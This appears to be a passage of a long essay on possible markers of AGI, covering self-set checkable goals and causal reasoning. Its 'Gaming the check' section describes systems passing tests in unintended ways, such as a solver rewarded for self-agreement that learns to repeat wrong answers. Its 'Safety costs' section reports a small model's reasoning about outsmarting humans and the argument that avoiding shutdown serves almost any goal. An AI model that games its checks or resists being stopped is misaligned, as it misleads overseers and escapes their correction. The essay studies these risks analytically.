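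Colas and colleagues use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. The idea comes partly from research on children, who spend much of their time on problems that nobody set them. An autotelic agent repeats a cycle:

1. It observes its surroundings.
2. It picks a goal from those it can represent.
3. It acts on a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that takes the goal as one of its inputs. A robot arm in the same position will move differently depending on whether it is trying to touch a ball or open a drawer.
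4. It scores the result with the goal's test.
5. It uses the score to improve its policy and its way of picking goals. Some agents also revise their descriptions and tests.

The agent can also learn from failed attempts. If it tries to push a block left with the arm but pushes it right, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of pushing the block right.

The agent also needs a way to decide which goals deserve practice. Suppose a robot arm has the following record:

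| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the ball | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Lift a table that is bolted to the floor | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Open the drawer | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

One approach is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent achieves about half the time. This avoids trivial and impossible goals, but the agent might keep tossing the coin indefinitely. Another approach is to pick goals where the success rate is changing fastest. The agent would then ignore the coin, where its success rate stays the same, and practise stacking blocks, where it is improving, and opening the drawer, where it is getting worse. Because this approach counts falls as well as rises, it also helps with continual learning by returning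 the agent to abilities it is losing.

For most of the autotelic agents in the survey, engineers define the possible goals in advance, such as all the positions in a maze, and the agent only picks among them. Even agents that build goals from their own experience tend to set goals close to what they have already encountered. One exception is IMAGINE, an algorithm that combines words from earlier goals to make new goals. Colas and colleagues report that these invented goals helped agents explore and handle unfamiliar cases.

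It can also be unclear whether the agent is the one choosing. In Agent57, a game-playing program, a mechanism sets the balance between scoring points and exploring at the start of each round. Its designers presented this mechanism as a training technique separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count the mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 sets its own goals, even though its behaviour is the same. Similarly, if a harness regularly prompts a language model for what to do next, the combined system sets its own goals, but the model by itself only responds to prompts.

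### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. One model acts as both the proposer, which invents small programming tasks, and the solver, which tries to do them. A program executor (ordinary software that runs Python code) checks the results.

Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model can build three kinds of task from such material:

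- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The executor tests the answer on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

Before the solver sees a task, the executor runs the program to check that it works and doesn't use certain risky packages. It then runs the program again and rejects it if the output differs, because a program with random output has no single correct answer.

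The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts, which gives a success rate s:

- reward = 0, if s is 0 or 1
- reward = 1 − s, otherwise

If the solver gets 2 out of 8 attempts right, the proposer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the solver gets 6 right, the proposer earns 0.25. The proposer earns nothing if the solver gets none or all right.

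This reward is highest for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A single success in 8 attempts gives a reward of 0.875. The formula also measures difficulty rather than progress, so it partly shares the problem of the coin. For example, a task based on a deterministic program could be a yes-or-no question that the solver can only guess at. The solver would be right about half the time and learn almost nothing, while the proposer kept receiving a reward of about 0.5.

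Training on self-made tasks still worked well, raising the average score of a 7-billion-weight coding version of Qwen2.5 on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, which is more surprising than the gain in coding because all of the practice tasks involved code. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-written problems.

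"Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The Qwen model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, which included many examples of reasonable programming tasks. People also chose code as the subject for practice and wrote the formula that defined a good task.

Learning to choose better tasks seems to have contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, a general-purpose Qwen model averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on tasks with reliable answers. Absolute Zero is good evidence that a model can learn from goals it sets itself, but weak evidence that it learned to set better ones.

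### Choosing what to practise from a random start

Stronger evidence that the choice matters comes from a system that starts with no knowledge. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) gave two models random weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time.

The researchers based the generator's reward on the learner's progress. They had first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily unpredictable by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. The progress reward is high when a program's output would push the learner's weights in the direction they have been moving during the second half of training so far. Material the learner has mastered produces hardly any push, and random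 bytes push in unrelated directions.

As the researchers added computing power, the learner became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. The researchers did use some natural text and DNA to choose the training settings. A learner that trained on programs sampled at random from the same language improved much more slowly. Since both learners could in principle have trained on the same programs, the difference is good evidence that selecting what to practise helped. Cowsik and colleagues still set the learner's overall purpose, which was to predict bytes.

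### The argument for treating it as a marker

The case for self-set checkable goals as a marker of AGI has four premises:

1. Working out which goals are worth pursuing takes intelligence.
2. Whoever supplies all of a system's goals therefore supplies part of the intelligence behind its results.
3. Without an independent check, a system learns nothing from a self-set goal and can simply declare that it has succeeded.
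4. A system that sets its own checkable goals therefore does part of the work that people do for other systems, and other people can confirm that it has done so.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, goes further and makes choosing goals a requirement. Thomas defines AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanations without limit. Such a system needs "policy authoring", Thomas's term for the ability to use what it has learned to create, change or delete its own objectives, because a system with fixed objectives would only look for the errors those objectives made relevant. The requirement follows fairly naturally from this definition, but someone who defines AGI by performance at work has no reason to accept it.

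The first two premises are plausible. In research especially, finding a question that is both important and answerable can be harder than answering it. But goals vary in how much intelligence they supply. "Prove this theorem" may reflect years of somebody's insight into what is provable, while "make money" reflects almost none.

The third premise is too strong, as an experiment on systems like Absolute Zero shows. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the executor's two jobs, which are filtering out tasks whose programs fail or give inconsistent output and supplying the correct answers that determine the rewards. In some runs, they based rewards on how often the solver agreed with itself instead of on the correct answers. The solver attempts each task 16 times, and an answer that appears 12 times earns a reward of 12/16 = 0.75. If all 16 answers are the same,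 each earns 1, even if they are wrong.

The model began with an accuracy of about 14% on the coding tasks.

| Basis of the proposer's reward | Basis of the solver's reward | Final accuracy with the filter | Final accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor's answer | Executor's answer | 71% | 0.2% |
| Executor's answer | Agreement among attempts | 67% | 0.2% |
| Proposer's own answer | Agreement among attempts | 67% | 0.7% |
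| Proposer's own answer | Executor's answer | Not tested | 0.6% |

With the filter, the model learned nearly as well when none of its rewards depended on the executor's answers as when all of them did. A system can therefore learn from self-set goals without outside marking, as long as something outside it has confirmed that the tasks have definite answers. Without the filter, performance collapsed whatever the reward. When rewarded for agreement, the solver learned to repeat one answer and earned almost full marks while being almost always wrong, which supports the claim that a system can declare its own success. When the executor marked the answers, the training set filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the marks were largely meaningless.

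Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler language, where every valid program has one definite output. Without the filter, solvers marked by the executor stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. The third premise should therefore be that learning from self-set goals needs an independent check somewhere in the process, which may be built into the environment.

### Whether choosing goals is an ability

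A common objection to this marker is that choosing goals is a matter of autonomy, not ability. Sarma and colleagues use a definition of AGI that emphasises "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit", and Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale. A company can replace a model's complete freedom with a strict list of tasks without making the model less intelligent.

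This is right about permission to choose goals, but choosing them well is an ability, and systems with the same freedom can use it very differently. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed the recipe. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contained clues to others. Afterwards, a surprise test covered all six potions and two new ones.

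In 40% of rounds, people succeeded in brewing the potion they had chosen, and they got 64% right when the test asked for the six familiar potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test. They had found a recipe that worked and kept using it, so they learned little about the others. Most models also preferred the easier potions more strongly than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It varied its choices and scored almost perfectly on the six familiar potions.

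The game shows that success at self-chosen goals can be misleading, because a player can succeed by choosing goals it has already mastered. It doesn't show that models can't choose well, since a model that kept making the same potion may reasonably have assumed that the aim was to succeed as often as possible. All five main models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini's results suggest that the weakness isn't inherent in language models. Molinaro and colleagues also caution that matching people's choices isn't always desirable.

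Longer periods of freedom may cause other problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes evidence that language models in long conversations with themselves drift towards the same few themes, whatever the starting topic. A system that set its own goals for months would have to avoid this drift.

### Capable systems without goals of their own

It also seems possible to build a very capable system that has no goals of its own. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues proposed one called Scientist AI. It would form theories about the world and answer questions, with estimates of its uncertainty, but would not act to bring about any outcome. If it answered questions in every field as well as the best human experts, it would be odd to deny that it was generally intelligent just because it didn't set its own goals.

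This is a strong objection to making self-set goals a requirement for AGI, but a weaker one to using them as evidence. A marker can be informative when present even if its absence proves nothing. For example, speaking fluent Portuguese shows that someone can learn a language, but people who don't speak it may also be able to learn one.

A system without goals of its own could also show most of the ability needed to set them. Someone could ask it which experiment would teach us most about a disease, and how we would know whether the experiment had worked. Answering well would take the same judgement about what is worth pursuing as setting a goal does. Evaluators could therefore test goal-setting by asking for proposals, without letting the system pursue them.

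### The bias towards mathematics and code

A marker that requires checkable goals may favour systems that are good at mathematics and programming, because computers can check a proof or run a program in moments. Nobody can check so quickly whether a new school curriculum is better than the old one. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that always give the same output for the same input, so it also excludes most tasks that involve chance.

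After an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If Yudkowsky is right, progress will be fastest where tests are easy to run, and ability in those areas will be poor evidence of ability elsewhere.

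Researchers are trying to make more subjects checkable. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE, a successor to Absolute Zero, takes questions and reference answers from documents. Agent0, another successor, lets the model use tools and trains it on the answers most of its attempts agree on. These checks cover more subjects than a code executor does, but they are less reliable because a document can be wrong and most attempts can make the same mistake.

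*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) has language models write small programs that simulate causes and effects. Running a program gives the correct answer to a question about what would happen if something changed. A model improved by practising on simulators it wrote itself. But turning existing knowledge into a simulator is difficult. Even working step by step, a small model succeeded in only 52 of 100 attempts to convert a hospital scale for rating strokes into a program. Running a simulator also guarantees correct answers only about the simulated world, which may differ from the real one.

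A slow check can still be independent. The shoe shop's agent could test its theory about the boots by changing the size guide and seeing whether returns fell over the next three months. A check like this is enough to show that a system achieved a goal, but it is much less useful for training, where a system may need feedback on many thousands of tasks. The bias towards mathematics and code is therefore a bigger problem for training systems than for judging them.

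### Gaming the check

A test only stands in for a goal, so a system may pass it in an unintended way. Examples include the random bytes that worried Cowsik and colleagues and the solver whose answers always agreed with each other. A system that chooses its own goals can also choose trivial ones. The shop's agent could set itself the goal of sending one email to a supplier every day, which anyone could check.

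Fixing the test in advance, rewarding progress instead of difficulty, and checking the result in several ways can all make cheating harder. But no test of success can show that a goal was worth pursuing. Colas and colleagues accept that judging agents that set their own goals is partly subjective, because we want them to behave in ways we find interesting. The marker therefore needs both an independent check that the system succeeded and a human judgement that the goal was worthwhile. That judgement is much harder to standardise than the check, and people may well disagree about it.

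### Safety costs

Letting a system choose its own goals could be dangerous, because it might choose goals that people don't want. *Real AGI* points out that preventing anyone from stopping the work is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. During the Absolute Zero experiments, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that systems inventing their own tasks still need human oversight.

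The Llama example is weak evidence of danger because it is an odd passage from a small model solving programming puzzles, and the paper doesn't connect it to any harmful action. The argument about subgoals is more serious because it doesn't depend on the system having strange or hostile aims. An agent whose only goal was to reduce the number of returned boots would still achieve it more reliably if nobody turned it off.

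Neither point shows that goal-setting is a poor marker of intelligence, since an ability can be both impressive and dangerous. But if developers, for safety reasons, keep systems from choosing their own goals, we will see little of this behaviour even in systems that could do it well, so its absence may not mean that a system lacks the ability.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

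The check is highly independent. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that it is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after its release.

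If Alpöge and Claude's goal was to understand the primes better, the Lean check can't show that they achieved it, only that they proved the theorem. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Claude did not choose the main goal. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, and Alpöge had been drawn to it since his student days. The choice of approach was more collaborative. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion towards the end, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

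Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the result doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed months of guidance from a human mathematician. This standard is too high for general intelligence, since most people couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis however much guidance they had. Marcus's point is much better as an argument about goal-setting, because Alpöge used exceptional judgement to decide which problem to attack and where to look. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that Claude can help achieve a checkable goal, some evidence that it can find useful subgoals, and no evidence that it can decide which problems deserve attention.

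### A hypothetical discovery in biology

A discovery in biology could be harder to interpret than a proof. If a team of AI agents searched DNA databases and reported a new kind of enzyme, the agents might have decided for themselves what to look for, or people might have pointed them towards it.

If people steered the search, they supplied some of the judgement that seemed to come from the agents. To check this, outsiders would need to see the agents' instructions and a record of which leads the agents followed or dropped and who first recognised the result as interesting. A list of the agents' successful searches wouldn't show who had decided what to search for.

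The result would also be only partly checkable at first. Anyone with access to the databases could confirm that the DNA sequences exist, but no database search would show whether another laboratory had already found the same enzyme without publishing it. Finding out what the enzyme does would take laboratory experiments.

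## Causal reasoning: why predicting the effects of actions is thought to require more than correlation

Biologists can learn what an enzyme does by removing it from some cells and watching what changes. Comparing cells that happen to have the enzyme with cells that don't is less reliable, because the two groups may differ in other ways. This comparison shows only a correlation, which can mislead anyone who acts on it.

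Correlation is usually thought insufficient for predicting the effects of actions because two variables can move together without either causing the other. This happens when they share a common cause, called a confounder. For example, countries where people eat more chocolate tend to have more Nobel laureates per head. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) suggests that national wealth explains both. If so, getting people to eat more chocolate would not produce more laureates.

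A system that acts has to predict what its actions would change. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can learn to do this from data about what usually happens.

### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. Questions about aspirin can illustrate all three.

| Level | Activity | Question |
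|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How likely is someone who has just taken aspirin to have a headache? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

People often take aspirin because they have a headache, so those who have just taken it are more likely than others to have one. This doesn't mean that aspirin causes headaches. The counterfactual question is even harder to answer, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same headache without the aspirin.

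In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that answering a question at one level of the causal hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. He thought this severely limited machine learning, which mostly looked for associations. He wrote that no learning machine at the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. He concluded that AI could not reach human level without a causal model of reality. Language models can now give sensible answers to the cigarette question, so the dispute has shifted to where such answers come from.

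### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how a system produces its data. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts:

- U, the background variables, which depend on factors outside the model.
- V, the variables that the model explains.
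- F, a set of functions, one for each variable in V, that calculate its value from its direct causes.
- P(U), the probabilities of the different values of the background variables.

A simple model of a hospital that treats kidney stones might have these equations:

size = f₁(u₁)

treatment = f₂(size, u₂)

cured = f₃(size, treatment, u₃)

The background variables u₁, u₂ and u₃ cover everything else that matters, such as the patient's diet and the doctor's habits. Each equation runs only from cause to effect. A stone's size affects which treatment the doctor chooses, but choosing another treatment would not change how big the stone was when the patient arrived.

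The do-operator represents an action that comes from outside the system. To work out the effect of do(treatment = A), we replace the second equation with "treatment = A" and leave the others alone. Every patient then gets treatment A, whatever the size of the stone. P(cured | do(treatment = A)) is the share of patients cured in this altered system, while P(cured | treatment = A) is the share cured among patients whose doctors chose A in the original system. A randomised trial makes much the same change in real life, because a coin toss replaces the doctor's judgement.

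Bareinboim and colleagues use a dice game to distinguish observing a value from setting it. A player rolls two dice and reports their sum. If an honest player reports 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference between them is 0. But if the player has decided to say 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 only one time in six.

*Causal Inference* (2025) compares Pearl's approach with two other main frameworks. A review on a Columbia University statistics blog, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), questions whether his do-operator makes sense as a general construct. One difficulty is that some interventions are vague. A person could get down to 70 kilograms through exercise, surgery or illness, and these would affect health differently, so do(weight = 70 kg) doesn't specify a definite change. This is less of a problem for an AI agent, which chooses between definite actions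 such as sending a message or running a program.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

A standard example in statistics compares two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients.

| Patients cured | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

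Treatment A did better on both small and large kidney stones, but B did better overall. This happened because 263 of the 350 patients who got A had large stones, compared with only 80 of those who got B, and large stones are harder to cure. Stone size is a confounder, since it affected both which treatment patients got and how well it worked.

To find out how many patients each treatment would cure if everyone got it, we can use a formula that Pearl gives for cases like this:

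P(cured | do(treatment)) = Σ P(cured | treatment, size) × P(size)

The sum is over the two sizes. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The adjusted cure rates are therefore:

- for A, 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 83%
- for B, 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 78%

So A is the better treatment if size is the only thing that affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of a cure. Pearl points out that data like these can't test this assumption.

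Under a different causal assumption, B would be the better treatment even if every number in the table stayed the same. Suppose the 700 records came from a trial that assigned treatments at random, and the two groups were patients with normal and high blood pressure, measured after treatment, instead of patients with small and large stones. A would then have given many more patients high blood pressure, which made a cure less likely. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide this harm, so the right comparison would use the unadjusted figures, in which B has the higher cure rate.

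### Choosing an action

The standard way to choose between uncertain options is to compare their expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

expected utility of action a = Σ P(outcome | do(a), evidence) × value of the outcome

If a cure is worth 100, a failure is worth 0 and the treatments are otherwise equal, the expected utility is 83 for A and 78 for B. An agent that left out the do-operator and used the observed cure rates would get 78 for A and 83 for B. It would choose B for everyone and cure about 50 fewer patients per thousand than if it chose A.

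Correlations are enough if the agent has measured the right things. An agent that knew the size of each patient's stone could look up the cure rates for that size and correctly choose A. But it would need causal knowledge, which can't come from the table, to know that it should account for stone size and not for blood pressure after the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an imaginary example in which all three levels matter. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves all resistant patients who take it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

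| Quantity | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who took the drug | Association | 74% |
| Survival among patients who did not take it | Association | 32% |
| Survival if everyone took it | Intervention | 25% |
| Survival if nobody took it | Intervention | 40% |
| Share of the untreated patients who died that the drug would have saved | Counterfactual | 2% |

Giving the drug to everyone would do great harm, even though the observed survival rates make it look excellent. The doctors were still using it well, because the last figure shows that very few patients died who would have survived with it.

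### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate all of these figures because they had written the equations themselves. Researchers usually have only data and don't know the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at the next. "Almost never" means that if someone picked a structural causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of picking an exception would be zero.

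The proof gives two models that agree at one level but disagree at the next. In a simplified version of one example, patients fall into four groups of equal size.

| Group | Takes the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, so the data show no correlation between treatment and recovery. Giving everyone the treatment would still raise the recovery rate to 75%, because it would help group 4. If the last entry in the table were "No", the treatment would be useless, but the data would be the same because nobody in group 4 takes it.

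Similarly, knowing the effects of interventions isn't always enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose half of the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment might do nothing, or it might cure half of the patients and harm the other half. No trial could distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. If a treated patient died, the trial wouldn't show whether the treatment caused the death.

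There are exceptions between these two levels, such as a lamp that always does exactly what its switch does, but there are none between association and intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that observations never determine the effects of all interventions unless researchers add assumptions.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible, since it can still be done with those assumptions. The kidney-stone calculation, for example, used an assumption about stone size to get from association to intervention. The theorem shows that an assumption of this kind has to come from outside the observations, but it doesn't prevent a machine from having one or from doing an experiment.

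### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

The causal hierarchy theorem is about data, not about agents. Perhaps a system could make good decisions by some shortcut, without ever learning what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a sufficiently adaptable agent can't. Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent does nearly as well as possible after a very large set of changes to its environment. These include changes to any of the variables that affect its success, and random mixtures of such changes.
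- The agent knows what has changed but doesn't get to practise in the new conditions.
- No single decision is best in every situation.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its success. Predicting whether a patient is at risk usually fits this description, but driving a car doesn't.

Given these assumptions, an observer who knows the agent's utility function can work out an approximate causal model of the environment just from the agent's decisions. The model covers everything that affects the agent's success, including variables the agent can't see. The proof applies to almost all environments, in the same sense as before.

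A small example shows how the proof works. An agent has to say whether a lawn it can't see is wet or dry, and scores 1 point for a correct answer. We want to find the probability that the lawn is wet when someone turns on the sprinkler. The true probability is 0.8, but we don't know this and can only watch the agent.

1. We tell the agent that somebody has turned the sprinkler on. It says "wet".
2. We tell it that somebody has instead dried the lawn completely. It says "dry".
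3. We tell it that the sprinkler was turned on with probability q and that otherwise the lawn was dried. The chance that the lawn is wet is now 0.8 × q, so a good agent will say "wet" if this is above a half and "dry" if it is below.
4. We vary q until the agent changes its answer, which happens at q = 0.625. At that point the lawn is equally likely to be wet or dry, so the probability we want must be 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

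We can then do the same with the sprinkler off. If the probability is different, the sprinkler affects the lawn. Repeating this with other variables gives us the rest of the causal model.

An imperfect agent may change its answer at slightly the wrong point. An agent that never falls more than 0.1 points short of the best expected score could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so we would estimate the probability as somewhere between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, when the agent's shortfall is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. The reconstructed model may also omit weak causal links.

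Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so judging who is at risk requires knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could judge risk as well as the doctor would need similar knowledge.

The first assumption is very demanding. No doctor copes almost perfectly with every possible change, so the theorem doesn't show that doctors have complete causal models. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. They also think the theorem could be extended to agents whose decisions affect their environment, but they didn't prove this.

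### Agents that pursue many multi-step goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that do affect their environment. They asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment, rather than to cope with changes to it. The question goes back at least to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model.

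In this paper, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps and can include a choice, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

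Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can extract a world model from such an agent by watching how it responds to different goals. If p is the true probability of some result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. For example, a robot might have a worn-out button that opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the robot to press the button ten times and let it choose whether to aim for more than r openings or at most r. We give the two goals different first actions, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.

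When r is 2, the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, so a good robot chooses "more than r". When r is 3, the door has only a 35% chance of opening more than three times, so the robot chooses "at most r". Someone who saw the robot switch at this point could infer that the button works between about 26% and 35% of the time. With 100 presses, the range would narrow to about 29.6% to 30.6%.

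The formula shows that longer goals require better models. Suppose p is 0.3 and the agent always has at least 80% of the best possible chance of success. The model's error is then at most 0.072 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.023 for goals of 1,001 steps. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance would need a model with an error of at most 0.065 for the 1,001-step goals.

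Agents that only pursue immediate results are an exception. A robot that has one press to open a door needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can work out any of these probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always makes the best choice. Agents with longer-term goals may also know little about very rare events.

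Real agents often fail completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about success. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still extract a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on that assumption, though the environment was far simpler than a hospital or an office.

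The theorem is a good answer to Brooks because it shows that if an agent becomes capable enough, its behaviour will contain a world model even if its developers didn't build one in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers related theorems about decisions under uncertainty. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the original proof as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work.

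But a world model in this sense contains less causal knowledge than the earlier theorem requires. Suppose a robot knows that flipping a switch turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. This is enough for any goal involving the switch, lamp and fan. But the robot doesn't know whether the fan gets its power through the lamp, so it can't predict what will happen to the fan if somebody breaks the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

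### From the theorems to a marker of AGI

These results suggest an argument for using reliable causal reasoning as a marker:

1. To make good decisions, a system has to predict what its actions would change.
2. Observations of what usually happens don't settle this without further assumptions.
3. A general system has to keep making good decisions when its goals or surroundings change.
4. A system that can do this for enough goals or changes must have learned a model of what causes what.
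5. Unreliable causal reasoning is therefore evidence that a system isn't general, and reliable causal reasoning is evidence that it is.

The first premise has exceptions, because a system can follow rules that somebody else has worked out. A hospital computer that always recommended treatment A would make good decisions about kidney stones without predicting anything. It would make bad decisions only if something changed, for example if a third treatment became available. This is why the argument needs the third premise.

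That premise fits most definitions of AGI, but not the view that generality alone is enough. Under that view, a system that responds to any request, as the language models of 2023 did, could qualify even if it made many bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions.

The fourth premise depends on idealised theorems. Nobody performs near-optimally after every change, and most people's causal knowledge is patchy. Many good drivers couldn't say what would happen if they removed a particular part of the engine. If AGI is defined as human-level ability, then it needs only something like human causal knowledge, including the gaps. The premise is more convincing as the claim that the more changes a system can handle, the more it must know about causes.

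If general systems must have causal models, then lacking one counts against generality, but it doesn't follow that having one counts in favour. A chess program can predict exactly what each move will do to the board, and it is still a narrow system. Good causal reasoning is strong evidence of generality only if the system shows it in many unrelated subjects. Goal-setting differs from causal reasoning because a system that never sets its own goals might still be generally intelligent.

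It is also hard to tell whether a system has a causal model. Both theorems show that an observer could extract the model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent could describe it or even uses it to plan. A cyclist knows how to steer to avoid falling, but might explain it badly or wrongly. Similarly, a system might fail a written test on cause and effect but act sensibly, or write an excellent explanation of confounding and then choose treatment B. If we care about whether a system can act well, its decisions are better evidence than its explanations.

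### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models "may talk causality but are not causal". In their view, a model that answers a causal question correctly is repeating causal facts that people have written down.

Zečević and colleagues' main example is that it gets colder as you go up a mountain. A scientist could discover this by measuring the temperature at many altitudes and working out which variable affects the other. A language model can get the same answer from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues think that learning from the measurements arguably amounts to understanding, while reading the article doesn't. They add that a model that learns from text will also pick up false claims, which would explain why its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

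They admit that they can't prove this. To prove it, they would have to find the causal facts in the training data and show that repeating them was the best way for the model to reduce its training error. They consider this infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they instead tested how well models answered causal questions.

Some of the questions were about chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% of these right. It got them all right when the prompt included a few worked examples, although it may only have been copying the method. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, and scored 92% on questions about everyday physics, compared with 61% for GPT-3. Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4 might have seen these questions in training, because an earlier version of their paper was already online. They also report that GPT-4 was no better than the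 older models at recovering known networks of causes.

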